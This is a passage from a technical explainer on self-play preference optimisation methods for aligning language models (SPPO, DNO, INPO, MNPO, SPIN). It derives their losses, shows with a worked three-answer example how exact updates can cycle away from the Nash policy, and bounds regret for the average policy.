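Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem. An algorithm such as PPO can search directly for a policy that maximises the average of $r_t(y) - \eta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y)\big)$, which does not contain $Z_t$. Swamy and colleagues do this in experiments with simulated robots. Their opponent is a queue of recent samples, typically 10 to 100, and the reward of a new sample is its win rate against the queue. The queue does not work for language models, because a fair comparison needs two responses to the same prompt. Rosset and colleagues add that such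 fully online training needs a running estimate of the average reward to reduce noise, but in self-play the reward itself keeps changing.

The alternative is to treat the round as a fitting problem. Rearranging the formula for the update target gives

$$\log\frac{\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \frac{r_t(y)}{\eta} - \log Z_t$$

A language model can compute the probability of any response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. One can therefore sample responses, estimate their rewards, and adjust the new policy until the log-ratio on the left matches the value on the right. The only unknown is $\log Z_t$, which SPPO, DNO and INPO handle in different ways.

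### SPPO replaces the unknown with a constant

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, substitute $1/(2\eta)$ for $\log Z_t$. Their method has the same full name as SPO, although the two groups worked independently, and the usual abbreviation is SPPO. It minimises a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\hat r_t(y) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^{2}\right]$$

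The estimated reward $\hat r_t(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats each of $K$ responses sampled from $\pi_t$. The update should raise the probability of responses with a reward above 1/2, lower it for those below 1/2, and leave it unchanged at 1/2. In the experiments, $K$ is 5 and the judge is a small preference model called PairRM. The average includes the comparison of $y$ with itself, which counts as 1/2, so a response that is certain to beat the other four gets 0.9. Wu, Sun and colleagues estimate rewards from all five responses but train only on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones.

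The constant 1/2 is a good approximation of $\eta\log Z_t$ when $\eta$ is large, because the exact value is never below 1/2 and approaches it as $\eta$ grows. In the round worked out above, the exact value is 0.502. Using 0.5 instead would give the three answers target probabilities of 0.381, 0.312 and 0.312. These sum to 1.005, so no policy can match them exactly, though one can come very close.

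The experiments are far from that regime. Wu, Sun and colleagues use a step size of 1,000, which corresponds to $\eta = 0.001$. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons then has a target log-ratio of 100, so its probability should grow by a factor of about $10^{43}$. If such responses already make up even a tiny share of what the model writes, the target is impossible, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. One of the paper's justifications for the constant does not solve this problem. It assumes that one response in every pair is certain to win, and that each of the two is equally likely to be the winner. With many samples, every response would then have a reward of 1/2, leaving nothing to learn.

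Reducing the loss still raises the win rate against $\pi_t$ at first, because when $\pi$ equals $\pi_t$ at the start of a round, the expected gradient of the loss is proportional to that of the negative win rate. Any other constant in place of $\log Z_t$ would give the same expected gradient at that point, because no change to the policy can raise the average log-probability of the responses it currently generates. The choice of constant affects only the noise and the later course of training. Wu, Sun and colleagues accordingly describe SPPO as a "semi-online" version of policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes PPO. With $\eta$ this small, training moves the policy towards the target but has to stop well short of it. How far the policy moves depends on the optimiser's learning rate and the number of training steps.

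### DNO and INPO compare two responses

$Z_t$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another therefore removes it, by the same device that DPO uses:

$$\eta\log\frac{\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \eta\log\frac{\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)} = r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2)$$

Direct Nash optimisation, or DNO, is the method of Rosset and colleagues. Write $\Delta_\pi$ for the left-hand side with a candidate policy $\pi$ in place of the target, and $\Delta_r$ for the difference in rewards on the right. DNO passes both through the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns them into probabilities, and minimises the cross-entropy between them:

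$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DNO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(y_1,y_2)}\big[\sigma(\Delta_r)\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi) + \sigma(-\Delta_r)\log\sigma(-\Delta_\pi)\big]$$

The loss for a pair is lowest when $\Delta_\pi = \Delta_r$. In the first round of the example, A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, so $\sigma(\Delta_r)$ is about 0.525. The loss on that pair is lowest when the odds of A against B have grown by a factor of $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, which matches the update target.

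The equation holds for every pair of responses, regardless of their source. DNO can therefore train on a teacher model's responses alongside the policy's own, although with limited data the choice of pairs affects how accurately DNO can estimate the new policy. However, the loss requires each response's reward, which takes many comparisons to estimate.

INPO, short for iterative Nash policy optimisation, needs only one verdict for each pair. Zhang and colleagues also add a penalty $\tau$ for moving away from the reference policy, which changes the update target to

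$$\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}\;\exp\!\big(r_t(y)/\eta\big)$$

If $\tau/\eta$ is 0.1, each round mixes one tenth of the reference policy's log-probability with nine tenths of the current policy's before it adds the reward. With $\tau = 0$ the formula is the earlier one. With $y^+$ and $y^-$ again standing for the winner and the loser, define

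$$h_t(\pi) = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \frac{\tau}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)} - \left(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\right)\log\frac{\pi_t(y^+)}{\pi_t(y^-)}$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{INPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_t(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Every winner has the same target, $1/(2\eta)$, however narrowly it tends to win. The same two responses can be compared more than once with different verdicts, so the average target depends on how often each wins. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0$, the target is 1. A beats B in 80% of their comparisons, and the loss then pulls the gap between their log-ratios towards +1. In the other 20%, it pulls the gap towards −1. The average target is therefore 0.6. For B against C it is 0.4, and for C against A it is 0.2.

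These three gaps form a cycle, so no policy can produce all of them. The least-squares fit puts the log-ratio of A 0.2 above those of B and C, which are equal. This gives the update target from the first round, (0.379, 0.310, 0.310). Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss with single verdicts differs from the loss with exact rewards only by a constant independent of $\pi$, so the two have the same minimiser.

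The proof requires both responses to be independent samples from $\pi_t$. In the training runs, Zhang and colleagues sample eight responses for each prompt, use a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst, and train on that pair. The tournament takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The equivalence does not hold exactly, because a winner and a loser chosen from eight responses are not two independent samples.

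Wu, Sun and colleagues prefer SPPO partly because losses on pairs have another weakness. Such a loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it has the same value whether the winner's probability doubles and the loser's stays the same, or the winner's halves and the loser's falls to a quarter. They cite earlier work in which DPO lowered the probability of losing responses but barely changed that of winning ones. If comparisons covered every response, the problem would disappear, because probabilities sum to 1 and the correct ratios would determine the correct probabilities. With one pair per prompt, probability can move to unjudged responses. SPPO makes this less likely by setting a separate target for each response, although its targets depend on the approximate constant.

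### How DNO becomes repeated DPO

In practice, Rosset and colleagues replace this cross-entropy loss with the DPO loss relative to $\pi_t$, which needs only a label for which response is better:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\tilde\eta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_t(y^+)} - \tilde\eta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_t(y^-)}\right)\right]$$

The two losses agree if the weight $\sigma(\Delta_r)$ on the better response is 1 and the weight on the other is 0.

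In the original units, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $\Delta_r$ is at most 1 and the weight on the better response is at most $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Even if one response beats everything the policy generates and the other loses to everything, the exact loss puts a weight of about 0.27 on the worse response.

Rosset and colleagues get around the limit by multiplying all rewards and $\eta$ by the same number $c$, which leaves $r_t/\eta$, and so the update target, unchanged. But the weight becomes $\sigma(c\,\Delta_r)$ and the coefficient in the loss becomes $\tilde\eta = c\,\eta$. With $c = 10$, a pair whose rewards differ by 0.5 has a weight of 0.993, so treating the label as certain does little harm, but a pair whose rewards differ by 0.1 has a weight of only 0.73. A larger $c$ would bring that weight closer to 1 as well, but it would weaken the guarantee on how accurately the data determine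 the new policy. The algorithm therefore keeps $c$ moderate and discards the close pairs.

The approximation removes the minimum of the loss on a pair. With a weight of 0.993, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two log-ratios is $5/\tilde\eta$ in this example. With a weight of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so, as in SPPO, the size of the step depends on how long training continues as well as on the penalty.

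Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the practical algorithm from its published description and found another difference between it and the theory. Their judge reads six responses to a prompt together and rates each from 0 to 6. A response rated 5 or more can serve as a winner, and its losers must normally be rated at least two points lower. A two-point gap does not correspond to a known difference in win rate, and Tsai and colleagues did not measure the relationship. They set $\tilde\eta$ to 0.1, but the theory gives no particular reason for this value. If $c$ were 10, it would correspond to $\eta = 0.01$.

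### Playing against more than one opponent

So far the opponent has been the latest policy, but it could also be a mixture of several past policies. Practical DNO partly does this, because each round reuses some pairs from earlier rounds. Tsai and colleagues' version reuses up to 30% of the previous round's training pairs, with their old ratings. SPO's queue can also hold samples from several recent policies.

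Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, make several opponents the centre of their method, MNPO. They argue that training against one opponent at a time leads to oscillation and to policies fitted too closely to that opponent. With $m$ opponents $\pi^{(1)},\dots,\pi^{(m)}$, the update target is

$$\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \left(\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi^{(j)}(y)\right)^{1/m}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta\, m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P\big(y\succ\pi^{(j)}\big)\right)$$

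where $P(y\succ\pi^{(j)})$ is the win rate of $y$ against opponent $j$. The opponents have two roles in this formula. The exponential contains the average win rate against them, which is the same as the win rate against a single opponent that picks one of them at random each time. So the reward part of the game has not really gained any players. Its effect is to make rewards change more slowly. In the second round of the worked example, C's reward is 0.028 above B's against the latest policy, but only 0.014 above it against an equal mixture of the first two policies. The product in front of the exponential is a geometric average of the opponents' probabilities, and it keeps the new policy close to all of them instead of just the latest.

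In the version that Wu, Huang and colleagues train against past policies, only the second role is clearly present. The loss compares two responses from the current policy. Past policies enter only through the probabilities they give to those responses, with adjustable weights, so they mainly limit how much the new policy changes. The same framework treats INPO as a three-player game because its loss contains $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, although INPO never uses the judge to compare responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with others. The MNPO runs against past policies lasted only three rounds and took their preferences from a reward model, so they do not test whether several opponents help when preferences are cyclic.

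Another variant gives each player its own judge, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. The game is then not zero-sum, and Wu, Huang and colleagues state that the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

### SPIN imitates a dataset

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, has a similar name and almost the same loss as practical DNO, but its goal is different. It has no judge. The winner is always a response $y$ from a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of good examples, and the loser is always a response $y'$ that the current policy has written to the same prompt:

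$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D},\;y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right)\right]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ appears in this loss where $\tilde\eta$ appears in practical DNO. If the policy comes to generate responses with the same probabilities as the dataset's source, winners and losers become indistinguishable and the loss no longer favours any change to the policy. SPIN thus aims to reproduce the dataset, whereas a Nash policy may be better than every example in it. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses SPIN as a different game, in which one player learns a reward that separates the dataset's responses from the model's and the other changes the model to reduce the difference.

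Li and colleagues point out that the labels become misleading when the model's response is at least as good as the example. Counts from Tsai and colleagues suggest that this can happen early. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with GPT-4o as both judge and teacher. In the first round, the selected pairs included 25,093 in which a teacher's response beat the model's and 2,373 in which the model's won. By the third round, the counts were 6,057 and 7,602. The selection rules somewhat favoured the model, which had five responses to the teacher's one and needed a smaller margin to win. Even so, always labelling the teacher's response the winner would have contradicted the judge on more than half of these third-round pairs.

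## How far does each policy move from its predecessor, and does beating it mean progress?

Suppose each round's update reaches its target exactly, so that $\pi_{t+1} = \tilde\pi_{t+1}$. This isolates the behaviour of the update rule from errors due to limited data. As before, the formulas are for a single prompt.

### The new policy beats the old one

The update target maximises $P(\pi\succ\pi_t) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$. Keeping the old policy would give this quantity a value of 1/2, because a policy wins half its comparisons against itself and the divergence is zero. The maximum is therefore at least 1/2, which means

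$$P(\pi_{t+1}\succ\pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

Rosset and colleagues derive this bound for DNO and call the result monotonic improvement.

A little algebra turns the bound into an equality. The new policy's gain over an even chance is $\sum_y \big(\pi_{t+1}(y)-\pi_t(y)\big)\,r_t(y)$, and the update formula gives $r_t(y) = \eta\log\big(\pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)\big) + \eta\log Z_t$. After substitution the constant $\eta\log Z_t$ drops out, since both sets of probabilities sum to 1, and what remains is

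$$P(\pi_{t+1}\succ\pi_t) - \tfrac12 \;=\; \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})$$

For small steps, the two divergences are almost equal, so the true gain is about twice the guaranteed one. In the first round of the worked example, with $\eta = 0.5$, the divergences are 0.00463 and 0.00454. The inequality guarantees a win rate of at least 0.5023, and the actual win rate is 0.5046.

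### A limit on the step

The equality also limits how far a round can move the policy. Let the step $\delta$ be the total variation distance between $\pi_{t+1}$ and $\pi_t$. Each of the two divergences is at least $2\delta^2$ by Pinsker's inequality, so the gain is at least $4\eta\delta^2$.

The gain is also at most $\delta$. The update moves a total probability of $\delta$ from some responses to others, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no part of that probability can gain more than 1 in reward. Putting the two together gives $4\eta\delta^2 \le \delta$, and so

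$$\delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{4\eta}$$

If the rewards span a narrower range $R$, the same argument gives a bound of $R/(4\eta)$. The rewards in the first round of the example differ by 0.1, so the bound is 0.05, and the actual step is 0.046.

A large penalty keeps each policy close to its predecessor. With $\eta = 5$, no round can move the policy by more than 0.05 in total variation or give it a win rate above 0.55 over its predecessor. The bound on movement, $1/(4\eta)$, is useless when $\eta$ is 0.25 or less, because total variation never exceeds 1. SPPO's setting of $\eta = 0.001$ gives a bound of 250.

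### Beating the last policy can lead away from equilibrium

The *monotonic improvement* guarantee compares each policy only with the one before it, so it does not ensure steady progress overall, despite its name. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) says that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a player that beats its latest version should also beat all the earlier ones. This can fail in a game with cycles. For the preference game, one can prove the stronger result that exact updates may move further from the Nash policy in every round.

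Suppose the Nash policy $\pi^*$ gives every response positive probability. No response beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time. If any response won less than half the time, the average score of $\pi^*$ against itself would fall below 1/2, which is impossible because every policy scores exactly 1/2 against itself. So every response, and therefore every policy, scores exactly 1/2 against $\pi^*$.

Now measure how far the policy is from equilibrium by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)$. Averaging the update formula over the responses of $\pi^*$ gives the change in one round:

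$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t) \;=\; \log Z_t - \frac{P(\pi^*\succ\pi_t)}{\eta} \;=\; \log Z_t - \frac{1}{2\eta}$$

$Z_t$ is the average of $\exp(r_t/\eta)$ under $\pi_t$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Since the average reward under $\pi_t$ is 1/2, $\log Z_t \ge 1/(2\eta)$, and the divergence never falls. It stays the same only if every response $\pi_t$ can produce has the same reward.

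The rise is also exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})$, the second term in the equality for the win rate. This divergence increases the new policy's win rate over the old one, but it also measures the move away from equilibrium. It is also the error in the constant that SPPO uses for $\log Z_t$.

In the first round of the example, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)$ rises from 0.087 to 0.092, although the new policy beats the old one. A larger update, with $\eta = 0.05$, beats the old policy by more, but the divergence rises to 0.56.

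### Forty more rounds by hand

In this example, with $\eta = 0.5$, each round adds $0.6 - 1.2\,\pi_t(C)$ to the log-odds of A against B, and $1.2\,\pi_t(A) - 0.4$ to the log-odds of C against B. Repeating these additions gives the following policies.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL of Nash policy from it | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.087 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.379 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.092 | 0.124 |
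| 6 | 0.546 | 0.166 | 0.288 | 0.112 | 0.043 |
| 16 | 0.382 | 0.034 | 0.584 | 0.143 | 0.063 |
| 26 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.749 | 0.170 | 0.224 |
| 36 | 0.256 | 0.487 | 0.257 | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 42 | 0.684 | 0.146 | 0.170 | 0.321 | 0.079 |

A becomes more common first because B is common and A beats B. C then grows at A's expense, and once C dominates, B becomes more common again. By the 42nd policy, A leads again and the policies have spiralled outward around the equilibrium. Every policy beats its predecessor, yet the 36th wins only 46% of comparisons with the 6th and 49% with the 1st.

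The duality gap both rises and falls over the run. It drops to 0.043 at the sixth policy, so stopping there would give a policy much harder to beat than the first. One turn later, at the 42nd policy, the corresponding low is 0.079. An increasing divergence from the Nash policy therefore means that the procedure does not settle, but not that each policy is easier to beat than the last.

As a safeguard, Rosset and colleagues suggest keeping the policies from all rounds and deploying the one that does best on validation data. Whether this helps with a cycle depends on the opponent used for validation. The 42nd policy wins 53.5% of comparisons against the first policy, and the 6th wins 52.1%. Validating against the first policy would therefore select the 42nd, although its duality gap is almost twice as large as the 6th's.

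### Smaller steps slow the spiral without stopping it

For large $\eta$, the divergence rises each round by roughly the variance of the rewards divided by $2\eta^2$. Doubling $\eta$ therefore cuts the rise per round to about a quarter. But the policy needs about twice as many rounds to complete a turn around the equilibrium, so the rise per turn falls only by about half. Close to the equilibrium of the worked example, a linear approximation gives one turn every 32 rounds at $\eta = 0.5$, and the distance from equilibrium grows by 87% per turn. At $\eta = 5$, a turn takes 314 rounds and the distance grows by about 6%.

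In continuous time, where steps are infinitely small, the drift vanishes and the policy circles the equilibrium forever. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove this kind of cycling for a broad family of learning rules in zero-sum games, with almost every path returning arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

Any fixed step size destroys this balance. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that two players who use multiplicative weights move away from an equilibrium that gives every move positive probability, and towards the boundary, where some moves have probability zero. The result also holds when the players' step sizes differ or decrease, and for related rules such as gradient descent. The paper notes that only the players' average strategies over time converge,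 although such algorithms are usually described as "converging to equilibrium". The theorem covers self-play, because two learners that start from the same policy remain identical.

Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion and studied what happens near the boundary. For any threshold, however low, there is a round after which at least one answer always has a probability below it. If the only equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability and the steps are small enough, at least two answers nearly disappear and recover infinitely often. The step-size condition is strict, requiring $\eta$ above about 52 in the worked example, and the theorem guarantees recovery only to a probability of about 1%. The hand calculation shows the same rise and fall at $\eta = 0.5$, where the theorem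 does not apply.

Randomness in play does not remove the drift. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies players who update after sampled moves, again assuming an equilibrium that gives every move positive probability. It proves that once their strategies leave any closed region away from the boundary, the expected time until they return is infinite. A broader theorem in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) rules out staying near equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games, but its assumptions exclude classical rock-paper-scissors, the simplest preference cycle.

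Practical losses behave similarly on a small game. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on three answers whose preferences form a cycle, two with probability 0.9 and the third with 0.8. Exact multiplicative weights moved away from the Nash policy, and SPPO followed nearly the same path despite its approximate constant. Repeated DPO was more erratic. Each round made one answer nearly certain, and the next batch of comparisons favoured the answer that beats it, so the policy kept jumping from one answer to another. The cycle in this game is unusually strong, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate how often it occurs in language model training.

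### When the Nash policy leaves some answers out

The proof of drift needs an equilibrium that includes every response. For a language model this is hardly ever realistic, since most possible responses are nonsense and the Nash policy gives them no probability. In the general case,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) - \frac{P(\pi^*\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12}{\eta}$$

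The middle term pushes the policy outwards as before. The last term pulls it inwards whenever the Nash policy $\pi^*$ wins more than half its comparisons with the current policy, which happens as long as the current policy gives enough probability to responses that lose to $\pi^*$.

In the earlier case, a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability 0.7, $b$ to $c$ with 0.7 and $a$ to $c$ with 0.6, so the Nash policy always answers $a$. If the current policy gives all three answers equal probability and $\eta = 0.5$, the outward term is 0.013 and the inward term is 0.200. The round raises the probability of $a$ from 33% to 40%, which is real progress towards the Nash policy.

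Bailey and Piliouras prove that, when no equilibrium includes every move, play converges to the smallest set of moves that contains all the equilibria. If a prompt has a Condorcet winner, that set is a single answer, and self-play converges to it. If three answers form a cycle and each beats every answer outside the cycle, self-play discards the rest and then spirals among the three. So the drift is a problem for prompts without a Condorcet winner.

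### What a vanishing step proves

When training barely changes the policy any more, it appears to have converged. If an update leaves the policy exactly unchanged, the formula implies that all the responses the policy gives have the same reward, which must be 1/2. If the policy also gives every possible response some probability, no response beats it more than half the time, so it is a Nash policy.

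If the policy gives some responses zero probability, the conclusion fails, because the update cannot raise their probability above zero. In the worked example, a policy that always answers B never changes, even though A beats B 80% of the time.

If the starting policy gives every response some probability, exact updates never reduce any of those probabilities to zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. At $\eta = 0.5$, a policy that answers A with probability 0.98, and B and C with 0.01 each, has a next step of 0.004, less than a tenth of the step in the first round. But its duality gap is 0.19, larger than the 0.13 of the example's starting policy.

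The step size $\delta$ limits the duality gap if no response is too rare. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response. When $\delta$ is much smaller than $p_{\min}$, the update formula implies that the gap is at most about $4\eta\delta/p_{\min}$. This bound can be informative when there are only three possible answers, but a language model's $p_{\min}$ is so tiny that no measurable step would be much smaller than it.

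A policy can also barely change for many rounds before it changes a lot. Suppose B has disappeared, A dominates, and C has a probability of one in a million. C beats A with probability 0.6, so with $\eta = 0.5$ its log-odds against A rise by 0.2 a round. C takes 69 rounds to become as common as A, and in the first 46 of them no step exceeds 0.002. Few training runs for language models last nearly that long.

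Cheung could not rule out that the updates shrink to zero at an equilibrium of a smaller game with some moves missing. Exact self-play cannot converge to such a point unless it is also a Nash policy of the full game. If a missing response beat the limiting policy, its reward would stay above 1/2, and its probability would grow by a nearly constant factor each round until it was no longer missing. The policy could still linger near such a point for longer and longer periods. The argument is weaker for a real training run, because the judge compares only sampled responses, which will seldom include a one-in-a-million response.

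A high $\eta$ or a low learning rate also makes steps small, however far the policy is from equilibrium. A small step is therefore evidence of convergence only if the same settings produced larger steps earlier, and even then only for the responses that the policy still generates.

### Keeping part of the update fixed

Developers often mix the current policy with something older, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect over many rounds. It studies identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose exact solution has the same form as the update target. Its analysis uses two mixing weights, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Each round stays close to a policy proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, which is the current policy when $\alpha = 1$ and the fixed reference when $\alpha = 0$. A share $\lambda$ of the sampled responses comes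 from the current policy, and the rest from a fixed source. Exact self-play, as described so far, has $\alpha = \lambda = 1$. INPO's update corresponds to $\alpha = 1 - \tau/\eta$ and $\lambda = 1$.

Their first result concerns a symmetric cycle of three answers, where each beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the fixed policies give all three equal probability. Equal probabilities are then a fixed point of the update. A policy that starts nearby moves away from it and oscillates if

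$$\alpha^2 + \frac{m^2\lambda^2}{3\eta^2} > 1$$

Each round multiplies a small distance from the fixed point by the square root of the left-hand side. With $\alpha = 1$, this factor exceeds 1 for every $\eta$ if some responses come from the current policy. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 0.3$, the fixed point is unstable only when $\eta$ is below about 0.4.

A second theorem gives a condition for convergence from any starting policy that includes every response, under any preferences. In general it is enough that

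$$\alpha + \frac{(K-1)\lambda}{4\eta} < 1$$

for $K$ possible responses. This rules out $\alpha = 1$ altogether. It is also very cautious, since a language model has so many possible responses that the required $\eta$ would leave almost no learning. Chen, He and colleagues give a weaker requirement when each response has a clear preference against only a few others. Neither condition implies that the limit is the Nash policy of the original game.

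The third result covers *strongly transitive* preferences, where the answers have a consistent order and each is preferred at least as strongly over an answer further below it as over a nearer one. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy converges to giving the top answer every time. With $\alpha < 1$, other answers keep some probability, but the top answer can still take almost all of it. An advantage gained in one round carries over to the next with weight $\alpha$, then $\alpha^2$, and so on, so its total effect is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its initial effect, or ten times at $\alpha = 0.9$.

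Chen, He and colleagues call this outcome collapse and treat it as a failure, because the model loses its variety. In the preference game it counts as success, because the top answer is a Condorcet winner and the Nash policy is to always give it. The disagreement is over whether to aim for majority rule or diversity. Strong transitivity is also a demanding assumption, and every language model in the test described earlier violated it.

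A test of the theory on real data used preference probabilities built from human ratings in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people score responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, one quality was picked at random and the difference in scores was converted into a probability. This gave 118 sets of preferences with a cycle and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. Over 3,000 rounds, a higher $\alpha$ or a higher $\lambda/\eta$ on average produced stronger oscillation in the first group and more concentrated policies in the second. Each policy was a list of four probabilities, not a language model. The number of cycles is weak evidence about the raters, because judging each pair on a different quality can create a cycle even when the scores on every single quality are consistent.

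## Why does the average of all the policies converge?

In self-play, the policies can circle the Nash policy without getting closer to it, while their average does get closer. Something similar happens in rock-paper-scissors when a player repeats the sequence rock, paper, scissors. An opponent who knows which move comes next can easily beat this player, but one who has to pick a single move for the whole series can only break even, because the player makes each move a third of the time.

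After $T$ rounds, the average policy is the mixture

$$\bar\pi_T(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(y)$$

The average policy answers a prompt by picking one of the $T$ policies at random and drawing the whole response from it. In the worked example with $\eta = 0.5$, the average of the first 41 policies gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.336, 0.195 and 0.469, close to the Nash policy's 0.333, 0.167 and 0.5. The average's duality gap is 0.023, compared with 0.043 for the sixth policy and 0.079 for the 42nd.

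### Regret

Regret is the difference between what the best fixed choice would have earned over a series of rounds and what the learner earned. In self-play, the learner earns exactly 1/2 in every round, so the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y) - \frac{T}{2}$$

In the example, always answering A would have won an average of 20.98 out of 41 comparisons, one against each policy. The policies themselves won an average of 20.5, so the regret is 0.48.

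Dividing by $T$ turns regret into a statement about the average policy. The average of $r_t(y)$ over the rounds is the win rate of $y$ against an opponent that picks one of the $T$ policies at random, and that opponent is $\bar\pi_T$. So

$$\max_y P(y\succ\bar\pi_T) = \frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}, \qquad \mathrm{DualGap}(\bar\pi_T) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}$$

Since the best opponent can use a single response, the first equation covers every opposing policy. The second follows from the formula for the duality gap. Neither equation depends on how the policies were updated, so any update rule whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ will bring the duality gap of the average policy to zero.

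### Bounding the regret line by line

Take any opponent $\pi'$. The formula for the change in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)$ in one round holds for $\pi'$ as well as for the Nash policy, and rearranging it gives

$$P(\pi'\succ\pi_t) - \tfrac12 = \eta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\big] + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})$$

The next step is to add this up over $T$ rounds. In the square brackets, each round's second term cancels the next round's first, leaving

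$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(P(\pi'\succ\pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big) = \eta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_1) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{T+1})\big] + \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})$$

If an opponent $\pi'$ keeps winning, the updates move the policies closer to it. The divergence was only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_1)$ at the start, so this first source of gains is limited. If $\pi_1$ gives all $|Y|$ possible responses equal probability, the starting divergence is at most $\log|Y|$, and the first term is at most $\eta\log|Y|$.

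The second term comes from the outward drift that keeps the latest policy from settling. Each divergence in the sum equals $\log Z_t - 1/(2\eta)$, the amount by which the logarithm of an average exponential exceeds the average exponent. Hoeffding's lemma limits this excess to one eighth of the squared range of the exponents. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the exponents $r_t/\eta$ have a range of at most $1/\eta$, and each divergence is at most $1/(8\eta^2)$. Putting the two terms together,

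$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \le \eta\log|Y| + \frac{T}{8\eta}$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the bound on the average policy:

$$P(\pi'\succ\bar\pi_T) \le \frac12 + \frac{\eta\log|Y|}{T} + \frac{1}{8\eta} \qquad \text{for every } \pi'$$

A large $\eta$ reduces the drift but makes the policies slow to respond to a winning opponent. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{T/(8\log|Y|)}$, which makes the two terms equal and limits the excess over 1/2 to

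$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|Y|}{2T}}$$

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits the corresponding regret bound, $\sqrt{T\log|Y|/2}$, to Freund and Schapire.

### How many rounds does the bound require?

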